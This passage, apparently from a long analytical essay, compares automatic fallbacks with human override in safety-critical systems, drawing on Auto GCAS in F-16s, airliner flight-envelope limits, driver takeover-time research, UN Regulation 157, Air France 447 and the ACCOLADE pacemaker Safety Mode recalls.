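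Allowing for all these errors shrinks the safe set, so the fallback starts earlier and more often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that a Simplex system can give its complex controller only as much freedom as the certified region of its safe controller allows. They propose using several safe controllers and computing the region during operation to suit the circumstances. Their system kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. However, a rule that adapts during operation is harder for a person to approve in advance than a fixed number.

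Finally, the guarantee covers only the hazards that designers wrote into the rule. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work on automated driving mostly checks for local dangers such as collisions and running off the road. The paper adds checks on whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. An automated ambulance that stops safely at every junction where the way ahead is unclear would satisfy a collision rule but might arrive too late.

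### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

Auto GCAS, the system that saved the student pilot, is the strongest practical evidence for this view. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, the pilot in these accidents may have lost consciousness, become disoriented or been concentrating on a target.

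Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain map. It continuously computes the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with the ground ahead plus a safety buffer. According to Air Force Reserve Command, as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear. The rule doesn't depend on what the pilot intends. A pilot can fly straight at a ridge without interruption as long as a recovery would still work, so the rule is a version of the safe-set check in step 2.

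The automatic recovery waits this long because fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues summarise a 1995 study run to decide how long it should wait. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles, started a recovery when they became uncomfortable, and rated their timing and anxiety after each run. The designers measured the time left until a recovery would just scrape the ground, and used the pilots' responses to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. With less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have acted, so an automatic recovery is unlikely to interrupt one. A request for the pilot's permission and the pilot's answer would both have to fit within those 1.5 seconds.

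The designers put their requirements in an order that Hobbs and colleagues admit may seem counter-intuitive:

1. *Do no harm.* The recovery must not injure the pilot or make the aircraft uncontrollable. The system must not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must not act during landings, and the pilot must be able to switch it off. It must also record data about each activation.
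3. *Prevent collisions.* It must start the recovery when the predicted path meets the terrain and end it as soon as the aircraft is clear.

Preventing collisions is the lowest of Auto GCAS's design priorities, so its designers accepted that the system would sometimes let an aircraft crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports two fatal F-16 crashes in late 2014, when the Air Force had only begun installing the system. In one of them, the pilot became disoriented on a landing approach. Auto GCAS might not have saved him even if it had been installed, because it is blocked during landings to keep it from pulling up every time a pilot deliberately flies towards a runway.

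The pilot keeps a good deal of control under Auto GCAS. He can interrupt a recovery, start one himself, or choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying. Opponents of automatic action want people to have these powers to command and cancel, and the pilot has them, but Auto GCAS can act without waiting for him to use them. The power to cancel carries a risk, because a disoriented pilot may feel certain that he is climbing and stop a correct recovery.

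Before approval, the Air Force tested the system on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. If those tests had been a random sample of real emergencies, the results would show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about 0.2% of the time. But the tests were planned, so the true failure rate could be higher in conditions they didn't cover.

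The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. An executive at the Israeli subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gave a slightly higher count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Before the system entered service, the Air Force projected that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16, according to DefenceTalk. The official count has already passed the projection for people and is three short of the projection for aircraft.

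Each "save" rests on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is usually plausible but not certain. In December 2025, a Taiwanese F-16 pilot passed out in an aircraft without Auto GCAS and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. He woke after repeated radio calls from another pilot and flew home, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). If the aircraft had had the system and it had acted first, Taiwan's air force might well have counted him as saved. Pilots who would have recovered anyway are probably rare among real activations, because the system waits until almost no time is left. The counts also leave out false activations, so they show a substantial benefit but not the net effect.

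NOWnews also reports that another Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former instructor warned against blaming the missing system, because it depends on correct data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails.

Pilots' opinions of Auto GCAS are mostly favourable. Hobbs and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, report that pilots trusted it partly because its roll-and-pull manoeuvre was the one they had learned in training. The off switch also increased their trust. One pilot thought that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which explains why the designers worked so hard to avoid nuisance activations. A writer at Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system. These are stated attitudes, which don't show how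 often pilots switch it off. The US Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Hard and soft limits on airliners

Airliners raise the question of what to do when a conscious pilot wants to go further than the software allows, a question that Auto GCAS mostly avoids. Hobbs and colleagues count flight-envelope protection as a form of runtime assurance. The "envelope" is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and software can keep the aircraft inside the envelope.

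Airbus uses hard limits. In normal flight on the A320 and its successors, the pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees, exceed 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, or raise the nose so far that the aircraft stalls. Boeing has traditionally used soft limits. On the 777, the control wheel resists when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but she can bank further by applying more force.

Supporters of hard limits argue that they let a pilot use the aircraft's full performance. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computer will hold the aircraft close to its maximum lift. Without a hard limit, she has to judge how far to pull, and a frightened pilot may pull too little or too much. Supporters of soft limits answer that designers cannot foresee every emergency. The structure also has reserve strength, because certification rules require it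 to withstand one and a half times its limit load. In 1985 the crew of China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, pulled out of a dive at around 5 g, twice the normal limit, and landed the damaged aircraft with everyone alive.

That example supports soft limits on load more than it supports soft limits in general. A pilot about to hit the ground may reasonably choose to bend the wings. But stalling never helps her, because a stalled wing produces less lift, so a hard limit that prevents stalling does her no harm as long as the sensors are right.

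Automatic flight protections are not always right. In 2008, faulty readings of the wing's angle to the airflow led the flight computers on a Qantas Airbus A330 to push the nose down suddenly, twice, injuring more than a hundred people. The captain's first pull on the stick seemed to have no effect. Airbus computers remove some of the protections when they detect that sensors disagree, but the pilot then loses those limits just as the flight becomes difficult. This happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the crew stalled the aircraft after ice had blocked its airspeed sensors.

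It is probably better to judge each limit separately, by how reliable the measurement behind it is and whether a pilot could ever have a good reason to exceed it. Comparing the two manufacturers' accident records would not show which policy is better, because their aircraft also differ in age, routes and pilot training.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The objection that a rule covers only what its writers thought of still applies. The designers promise nothing outside ASTM's protected region. They must keep the system inside that region, but it may leave without any sign. A drone's wind sensor will detect a gale, but the drone may have no sensor that can detect a crane built on its emergency landing site since the engineers last updated the map.

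Supporters usually respond that the system should act automatically first, a person should then be able to override it easily, and a later review should be able to change the rule. Auto GCAS meets all three conditions, and so does the delivery robot once its supervisor can move it and its company keeps the data.

Each layer of oversight is weaker than it appears. An override does little to help an unconscious pilot, or the passengers in an aircraft with Emergency Autoland unless they know how to use the override. The control also has to be simple enough to use under stress, so it cannot offer a menu of options. Review may overlook cases where the system should have activated but did not, because a requirement to record every activation does not cover them. Some of these cases end in a crash and are investigated, but a pilot who recovers unaided just in time may never report the incident.

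Layers narrow the disagreement. Few people who want human control would require Auto GCAS to have a pilot's permission before it acts, and its designers never proposed removing the off switch. The two sides still disagree about whether a conscious operator should be able to cancel a correct activation. Airbus's hard limits would prevent this, whereas Auto GCAS would allow it. To choose between these approaches for a particular machine, its designers need to know how often operators are right when they try to cancel an activation.

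## Whether a person can take over in time

An operator can judge whether to cancel a fallback only if she has time to understand what is happening. People who want an override assume that she usually does, while supporters of automatic action assume that she often doesn't. The best measurements come from experiments on takeover requests in cars, where the task is slightly different. Pressing a cancel button is easier than steering, but deciding that the machine is wrong is probably harder than responding to a takeover request.

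### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pools 129 studies with 4,556 participants and is probably the largest meta-analysis on the subject. It defines take-over time as the time from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. Both figures are calculated from 520 group averages, each for one experimental condition, which range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation therefore measures how much conditions differ, and individual drivers vary more.

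Drivers' choices explain part of this range. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. Groups in urgent situations took over in 2.25 seconds on average, compared with 3.95 seconds for groups in no hurry. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first, so a long takeover time does not always mean the driver could not have taken over faster.

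Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time on average. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though only a handful of studies tested this. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. Age had no clear effect. In the earlier example of the car and the lorry, replacing the assumed 5 seconds with the average of 2.72 seconds cuts the distance needed from 97.5 m to about 63 m, still slightly more than the sensors' 60 m range.

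Averages are a poor basis for a safety limit because a few drivers take far longer than the rest. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, makes this point and cites a group of older drivers who had been reading and took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds between drivers. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that often fits reaction times, about 1 in 80 of these drivers would need more than 10 seconds. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve, since a small experiment has too few drivers to measure the slowest hundredth reliably. Zhang and colleagues add that studies exclude drivers who never respond from the average, although these are the drivers most likely to crash.

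### Touching the controls and understanding the road

A driver can grab the wheel before she understands why she needs to take over. Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment her hands return to the wheel, others up to her first deliberate steering or braking. Liang and colleagues prefer the later moment, which experimenters usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. They prefer it partly because the time a driver takes to get ready at the controls hardly changes between situations, perhaps because it is mostly reflex. But a driver can also turn the wheel 2 degrees in the wrong direction, so even this measure shows only when manual driving starts, not how well she drives.

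Speed and quality can even conflict. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or swerving hard. The review *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* found that the time available, practice, handheld tasks and silent failures (those without a warning) significantly affect how soon drivers act. More factors affect how well they drive afterwards, including fatigue, alcohol and trust in the automation, so a tired driver may take over on time and still drive badly.

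Recordings from real roads also suggest that the danger continues after the driver has acted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, whose cars steered and controlled their speed under the driver's constant supervision. In 2,031 of the takeovers analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time-to-collision (how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

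This does not show that the drivers made things worse, because they tended to step in when a gap was already shrinking, and a gap keeps shrinking for a moment after the driver brakes. These drivers were also supposed to be watching the road, and they mostly acted on their own initiative. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began before the automation disengaged. A driver who had been watching a film would probably do worse. The recordings do show that a safety assessment should continue past the moment of takeover.

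### What simulators cannot show

Almost all the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a fairly typical set-up at Delft University of Technology. Participants practised for ten minutes, including the takeover. They then sat in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h and worked on a memory task. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, the car issued a takeover request, 7 seconds (about 194 m) before a collision.

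Because the timing is random, participants cannot predict exactly when a request will come, but they know to expect one soon. A commuter whose car has driven itself without incident for six months has no such expectation. Practice and expectation both make people faster, so response times in simulators may be shorter than in real driving. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants may be less eager to respond quickly because nobody can get hurt in a simulator. They think simulators can still show which conditions slow drivers down, even if the times are wrong.

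Figures from real cars do not show which error is larger. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. However, these were most likely test drivers, who are paid to watch the road.

Issuing the takeover request earlier helps up to a point. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018), which analysed 753 simulated takeovers and checked its models against another 729, found that the time available strongly influenced performance, as did traffic density and practice. But Liang and colleagues conclude that performance gets worse again when the request comes much too early. A driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer,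 though they call for more research on this. The proposal is sensible, but a prediction that is right on average would still give the slowest drivers too little time.

### The takeover sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself within its lane at up to 130 km/h. It applies on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

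The car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects a failure that stops it from meeting the regulation, or an unplanned event that it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing.

| Time since the takeover request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual warning plus a sound or vibration, switches off films and other distractions on its own screens, and keeps driving |
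| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| After the stop | Switches off automated driving until the next engine start, and stays put until someone drives it away |

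The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it starts the manoeuvre, unless it has a severe failure, in which case it may start immediately. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed travels 361 m in the 10 seconds and another 163 m while braking. It must therefore be able to drive itself for more than half a kilometre after the request, and if a collision threatens in that time, it must brake or swerve by itself.

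These limits appear to be current. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the first four supplements to the 2023 text, and none of the summaries mentions the 4-second or 10-second limit (*UN R157*, 2022). Further amendments due for a vote in March 2027 concern approval procedures and safety management (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). In June 2026 the UN also adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

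The regulation uses "override" narrowly, to mean that the driver's input takes priority while the system stays active. Deactivation switches the system off. A driver overrides the steering by turning the wheel with enough force for long enough, and overrides the speed control by braking harder than the system does. Pressing a pedal without holding the wheel triggers a takeover request instead of switching the system off, so that an accidental press does not leave the car with no one in control.

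A driver can end a minimal risk manoeuvre by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel ends it only if the car also confirms that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road or the mirrors. The car may also weaken or ignore an input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre. These exceptions conflict with the regulation's introduction, under which the driver can override the system at any time. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026 to replace "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction. This would not remove the conflict, because the car can also delay deactivation.

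The regulation therefore lets the driver cancel, but part of this power depends on signs that she is fit to use it. This is a reasonable compromise between the two views, though a limited one, because a camera that checks where a driver is looking cannot check whether she has understood what she sees.

### Air France flight 447

In June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes while it was cruising at 35,000 feet. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and the automatic engine control disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. The flight computers also switched from their normal control law, the rules for turning stick movements into movements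 of the aircraft, to an "alternate" law with fewer protections.

The co-pilot who was flying announced almost at once that he had the controls. This was an excellent takeover time by the standards of the driving experiments. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Valid speed readings had returned within about a minute of the disconnection. The captain, who had been resting, came back to the cockpit roughly half a minute later. None of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

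The alternate law lacked the hard limit that prevents a stall, so a pull on the stick that is safe on an Airbus in normal flight had become dangerous.

Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes a machine is in one mode while it is in another, or does not know what the current mode does. Automatic fallback makes this more likely, because the machine changes mode by itself, often while the operator is busy with whatever caused the change. A mode that keeps some automatic functions and drops others is especially easy to misunderstand. In the fallback mode on flight 447, the aircraft responded more directly to sideways movements of the stick, which kept the co-pilot busy levelling the wings. The computers still adjusted the horizontal stabiliser automatically, and moved it a long way in the nose-up direction as he pulled back on the stick.

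The stall warning probably added to the confusion. At very low speeds the computers treated their measurements as invalid, so the warning stopped even though the stall had not eased. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

Mode confusion may not be the whole explanation. The other co-pilot read out the message about the alternate law, and no recording shows what either of them believed about it. The pilots may have known which mode they were in but not thought about its consequences. The accident shows that two qualified pilots, later joined by a third, can fail to work out what is wrong even when they have minutes rather than seconds. It does not show that pilots usually fail at such a takeover, since other A330 and A340 crews had previously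 lost their airspeed readings in cruise and flown on safely.

Regulation No. 157 avoids one source of this confusion. When automated lane keeping switches off, the car may not automatically switch to another function that continuously steers or controls speed, so the driver does not have to work out which of those tasks is still hers. Steering support may fade out gradually while she adjusts to steering, and emergency braking stays on. Aircraft designers have less freedom to do the same, because a large fly-by-wire aircraft is much harder to fly with all its automatic functions switched off.

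### Whether training and better displays are enough

Defenders of human control can reasonably reply that these failures come from poor preparation. The BEA found that neither co-pilot on flight 447 had practised manual flying at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. It recommended that pilots get more of this training and that regulators consider requiring an instrument that shows the wing's angle to the airflow, so that pilots can see a stall directly.

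The driving research partly supports them. Drivers who have taken over once before do so about a second faster, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparing and training drivers would probably do more good than inventing new kinds of takeover request. They also found that drivers responded much faster to sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, although few studies compared them directly. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a separate review of 51 studies, links head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, to 14.8% shorter takeover times.

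The same review attributes a 64.7% reduction to takeover alerts. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues, who found that a takeover request saved 0.58 seconds compared with no request, about a fifth of the average takeover time. The two reviews pooled different studies in different ways, and the smaller figure is a safer basis for a design.

The benefits also may not last. The second takeover in an experiment usually follows the first within the hour, whereas a driver may wait months between real ones, and longer as the automation improves. Airlines can bring pilots back to a simulator regularly, but nobody does this with car owners. Displays have limits too. They can't wake a driver who has fainted, and the crew of flight 447 already had a written message and almost a minute of continuous stall warning. Another alarm would have done little for them, although an instrument that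 made the stall obvious might have helped.

Training and displays therefore strengthen the case for an override when operators are professionals who practise often and have some time to think. They strengthen it much less when the system is sold to the general public.

### A fallback that does not need the operator

Supporters of automatic action conclude that a system needs its own fallback if it cannot count on a person taking over. Regulation No. 157 takes this approach for cars. The takeover request gives the driver a chance to avoid an automatic stop, but safety is not supposed to depend on her response. If 1 driver in 80 needs more than 10 seconds, that driver's car stops unnecessarily on a motorway instead of continuing with nobody driving it.

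Flight 447 had no equivalent. When the speed readings failed, the computers handed the aircraft to the pilots, and nothing took over when the pilots lost control. A simple fallback that held pitch and engine thrust constant would probably have kept the aircraft flying for the minute or so until the readings returned. The instruments that measured pitch were still working, and an aircraft in steady cruise roughly holds its speed if its pitch and thrust stay the same. Such a fallback would have had risks in turbulence or if the engines had also failed, so a designer would have to test it before trusting it.

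The reply is weakest when the fault that calls for a takeover also damages the fallback. Under the regulation, a car that can no longer meet the requirements after a severe failure must aim for a safe handover to the driver, who then becomes the backup. Separate brakes, sensors and power supplies make this rarer but add cost. A manufacturer that leaves them out is relying on the driver, even if it claims otherwise in the manual.

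A stop also has to be safer than what it replaces. A car that cannot change lanes during the manoeuvre will stop in its own lane, with traffic coming up behind it. The regulation limits such cars to 60 km/h, which makes the stop less dangerous but still not safe.

### What to measure

For a given system, let *T* be the time from the takeover request until the operator has enough control to avoid harm, and *B* the time until harm occurs if nobody acts. The key quantity is the probability that *T* exceeds *B* across the situations in which requests actually occur, which cannot be calculated from the average of *T* alone. Tests must use ordinary users who don't know a request is coming, preferably after months of using the system. People who never respond must be counted as failures, not left out of the data. People who respond in time but do the wrong thing must also be counted as failures.

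To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 takeover in 1,000 fails, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 takeovers in a row without a failure. That is about two-thirds of the number of participants in all 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled. No laboratory will run such an experiment for each new model, but a fleet on the road could supply the data, since Regulation No. 157 already requires cars to store data on the interactions between system and driver. The manufacturer would learn how often drivers respond, how quickly they do so, and how the gap to the vehicle ahead changes in the next few seconds. It could limit the system to low speeds until the results were good enough.

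A right to cancel needs a different test, because a quick operator may still cancel the wrong activations. Trained operators would face a mixture of false and justified activations in a simulator, without knowing which was which. The measured cancellation rates would replace the invented ones in the earlier robot example. In a cockpit, the examiner could also record when the crew correctly names the problem, since she can learn very little from when someone takes hold of the stick.

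For some systems, the experiment is unnecessary because known response times already suggest that a person couldn't take over in time. Auto GCAS acts when about 1.5 seconds remain, while drivers in urgent situations took an average of 2.25 seconds just to begin taking over, even though most were in a simulator and expecting a request.

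## Whether the fallback is safer than what it replaces: medical devices

A fallback that works without the operator is worth having only if it leaves people safer than carrying on would. This is less obvious for a medical device than for a car that stops when its sensors can no longer detect the road, because the patient usually needs the treatment that the fallback reduces. A pacemaker in a basic mode may fail to trigger heartbeats that the patient's heart cannot produce on its own, and an insulin pump that stops delivers no insulin.

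### What medical rules ask of a fallback

A physiologic closed-loop controller measures something in the patient's body, compares it with a target and adjusts the treatment automatically. One example is a pump that changes the infusion rate of a blood-pressure drug according to the patient's measured pressure. IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing such controllers, dates from 2007 and was amended in 2013 and 2020. In the standard, "fallback mode" means the state the device enters when it can no longer control the treatment properly.

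The standard mainly governs how manufacturers develop a controller and leaves them to choose the fallback mode by analysing the risks. If the pressure sensor comes loose, the pump could stop, hold its last rate or switch to a preset rate. If it stops, a patient who needs the drug to keep their blood pressure up might collapse within minutes. Holding the last rate is better unless the sensor had been reading low for some time and had already driven the rate too high. A preset rate avoids that error but may not suit the patient.

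The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on the same technology in 2023, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. The FDA recommends that manufacturers plan for the loss of a sensor or another component, and that the device alert the clinician when it leaves automatic control and allow the clinician to take over. It warns that people who supervise automation can lose track of the patient's condition or get out of practice at adjusting the treatment by hand. It also recommends labelling that explains how the automatic mode works and what its limits are. These recommendations are not binding, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way.

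An insulin pump that adjusts its delivery using a glucose sensor is a closed-loop device of this kind. Implanted pacemakers fall outside the IEC 60601 series and have their own standards, but their designers must also choose a fallback state. These designers can rely less on a clinician, who is usually not with the patient when the fallback starts.

### Safety Mode in the ACCOLADE pacemakers

Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE family includes ordinary pacemakers and cardiac resynchronisation pacemakers (CRT-Ps), which pace both ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, so that they contract together. Each device has separate hardware for Safety Mode. Boston Scientific says this hardware is meant to keep the patient alive after faults that cause repeated resets, which indicate that the processor, its program or its memory is no longer sound. The hardware uses as few parts as possible and works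 independently of the main computer, much like the simple controller in runtime assurance.

An Accolade pacemaker falls back to fixed settings after three power-on resets within 48 hours, according to FDA's *Boston Scientific Corporation Recalls Accolade Pacemaker Devices*. In a power-on reset, the device restarts as if someone had just switched it on. Clinicians cannot reprogramme the fixed settings, which Boston Scientific (2025) lists in a letter to its customers.

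| Setting | In Safety Mode | What it means for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing mode | VVI (both ventricles in a CRT-P) | The device paces the ventricle unless it senses a beat there, and no longer coordinates it with the upper chambers |
| Rate | 72.5 beats per minute | The rate does not rise with exercise |
| Output | 5.0 V for 1.0 ms | A strong pulse that is likely to make the heart contract |
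| Wiring | Unipolar | The current runs between the lead in the heart and the pacemaker's metal case |
| Sensitivity | Automatic, 0.25 mV | The device can detect very small signals |
| Response to noise | VOO | The device paces at a fixed rate, whatever it senses |
| Magnet response | Disabled | Holding a magnet over the device has no effect |

For many patients these settings are adequate for a while. The danger is to pacemaker-dependent patients, whose hearts beat too slowly or not at all without pacing. Unipolar sensing uses the pacemaker's case in the chest as an electrode, so it picks up electrical activity from the chest muscles as well as the heart. If the patient lifts a heavy bag, the device may register the muscle signals as heartbeats and withhold pacing pulses. The noise response protects against this only when the device classifies the signals as noise.

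The Heart Rhythm Alliance, a coalition of patient charities, warns that muscle signals can stop pacing altogether in Safety Mode. Diathermy (heating tissue with an electric current) and even interrogation, in which a clinician reads data from the pacemaker, can do the same. A patient who depends on pacing may then collapse because their heart has stopped beating. With most pacemakers, a clinician can force steady pacing by holding a magnet over the chest, but Safety Mode disables that override.

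According to the FDA, a pacemaker also cannot leave Safety Mode, and a surgeon has to replace the device. This makes sense if the processor is broken, since letting a damaged processor control pacing again could be worse than keeping the crude pacing of Safety Mode. It makes much less sense if the processor works and something else caused the resets.

### A battery fault that caused the resets

In the ACCOLADE pacemakers, the problem was the battery. FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) traces it to the manufacture of the cathode, one of the battery's two electrodes. Boston Scientific says it has since reduced variation in lithium salt concentration, and that this improved the performance of newer batteries.

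The fault raises the battery's impedance, its internal resistance to current. A battery of voltage *E* and internal resistance *R* delivers only *E* − *IR* when the device draws a current *I*. In an invented example, a 3-volt battery has to supply 10 milliamps for a radio transmission. With a resistance of 20 ohms it still delivers 2.8 volts, but with 150 ohms it delivers 1.5, which may be too little to keep the processor running. Ordinary pacing draws far less current on average, so the same battery can still pace the heart. This fits the FDA's observation that affected devices are more likely to enter Safety Mode during telemetry (radio data transfer) or other high-power operations.

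The rule counted resets without establishing their cause, so three resets were good evidence of a broken processor only as long as nothing else often caused them. Safety Mode chiefly guards against a broken processor, and this processor was sound, so in that sense the activation was false. It was not false if the danger considered is the battery, which was deteriorating and which the patient needed someone to find out about.

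Safety Mode is a poor response to a weak battery because it drains the battery faster. The energy in a pacing pulse is proportional to the voltage squared times the duration, so a pulse of 5.0 V for 1.0 ms uses ten times as much energy as one of 2.5 V for 0.4 ms, a common setting in normal use. The FDA confirms that the mode uses more power and shortens the battery's life, and warns clinicians not to trust the battery estimate while the mode is active. According to the Heart Rhythm Alliance, Safety Mode is meant to pace for three months as a bridge to replacement, but clinicians can't rely on it lasting that long when the battery's impedance is high.

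The patient may not know that those three months have begun. The FDA says that only an office visit or remote monitoring can identify Safety Mode. Boston Scientific describes it as highly detectable, because the clinic's programmer (the computer that communicates with the pacemaker) shows a warning and the remote monitoring system, LATITUDE, issues a red alert. That is true for a patient with a working monitor at home. If a patient has no working monitor, has no symptoms and visits the clinic every 12 months, the mode would go unnoticed for six months on average, with a 75% chance of going unnoticed for more than three, assuming it is equally likely to start at any point between visits.

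### The recalls and software updates

Boston Scientific wrote to customers about the problem on 12 December 2024. MedTech Dive reported that the first recall covered about 13% of the ACCOLADE pacemakers built before September 2018. Patients kept their pacemakers unless the device entered Safety Mode or Safety Mode posed a particular risk to them. For those at risk, the company advised prompt replacement once the battery had four years or less left.

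| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | First recall, of a subset of devices |
| February 2025 | The FDA puts the recall in Class I, its most serious category |
| August 2025 | Boston Scientific releases a software update, SMR5, for the whole family |
| September 2025 | The company tells customers about unintended behaviours in SMR5 |
| October 2025 | The FDA classifies further recalls, mainly to get the update installed |
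| March 2026 | A second update, SMR6, and a wider recall |

SMR5 tests the battery regularly and raises an alert, fault code 1003, if it finds high impedance. If the impedance keeps rising, the device switches off wandless telemetry, the radio link that works without a wand held over the chest. This avoids the current surges that cause resets. In effect, the company added a milder fallback that acts before Safety Mode and gives up wandless communication instead of normal pacing.

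The milder fallback also had false and missed activations. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers* reports that some devices did not fully stop wandless telemetry after detecting high impedance, and that a nearby magnet could distort the battery test. FDA's *Boston Scientific Issues Correction for ACCOLADE Pacemakers and CRT-Ps* adds that the magnet problem led some devices to switch telemetry off unnecessarily. Boston Scientific's own investigation also found that the battery status could get stuck, though the company had no reports of this in patients.

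Boston Scientific told Cardiovascular Business that the unintended behaviours affected neither sensing nor therapy, but patients who lose the radio link also lose the remote monitoring that would reveal Safety Mode. Boston Scientific said that under SMR5, LATITUDE would show a red alert if wandless telemetry was disabled. The FDA explains that with SMR6, such a patient instead appears on a "Patient Not Monitored" page after 14 days. A clinic that rarely checks that page could miss the change for much longer.

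The FDA says SMR6 fixes the faults in SMR5, but the alert may still be too sensitive. Fault code 1003 can flag devices that would never have entered Safety Mode outside the clinic, and surgeons may then remove them too early. The FDA therefore tells clinicians to contact the company for individual follow-up advice when the code appears, and no longer recommends replacing a device as a precaution before high impedance is confirmed. A clinician's wand can also still trigger Safety Mode during a check-up in the clinic, where staff can respond. This risk applies to dependent patients without remote monitoring whose device is a CRT-P or a dual-chamber extended-life model with three years or less remaining.

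The March 2026 recall covers all CRT-Ps and dual-chamber extended-life pacemakers in the family, and standard-life models with a use-by date up to 30 June 2025. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Boston Scientific pacemaker* (2026) lists 718,456 pacemakers, excluding CRT-Ps. Boston Scientific is working on another update to improve the battery test and reduce early replacements. Regulatory approval affects how quickly such updates reach patients.

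### What the deaths and injuries include

The FDA reports four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries "associated with this issue" as of 18 March 2026. Its notice discusses high battery impedance, the faults in SMR5 and early replacement. The FDA does not say how many of these patients had a pacemaker in Safety Mode or how many were harmed by a pause in pacing.

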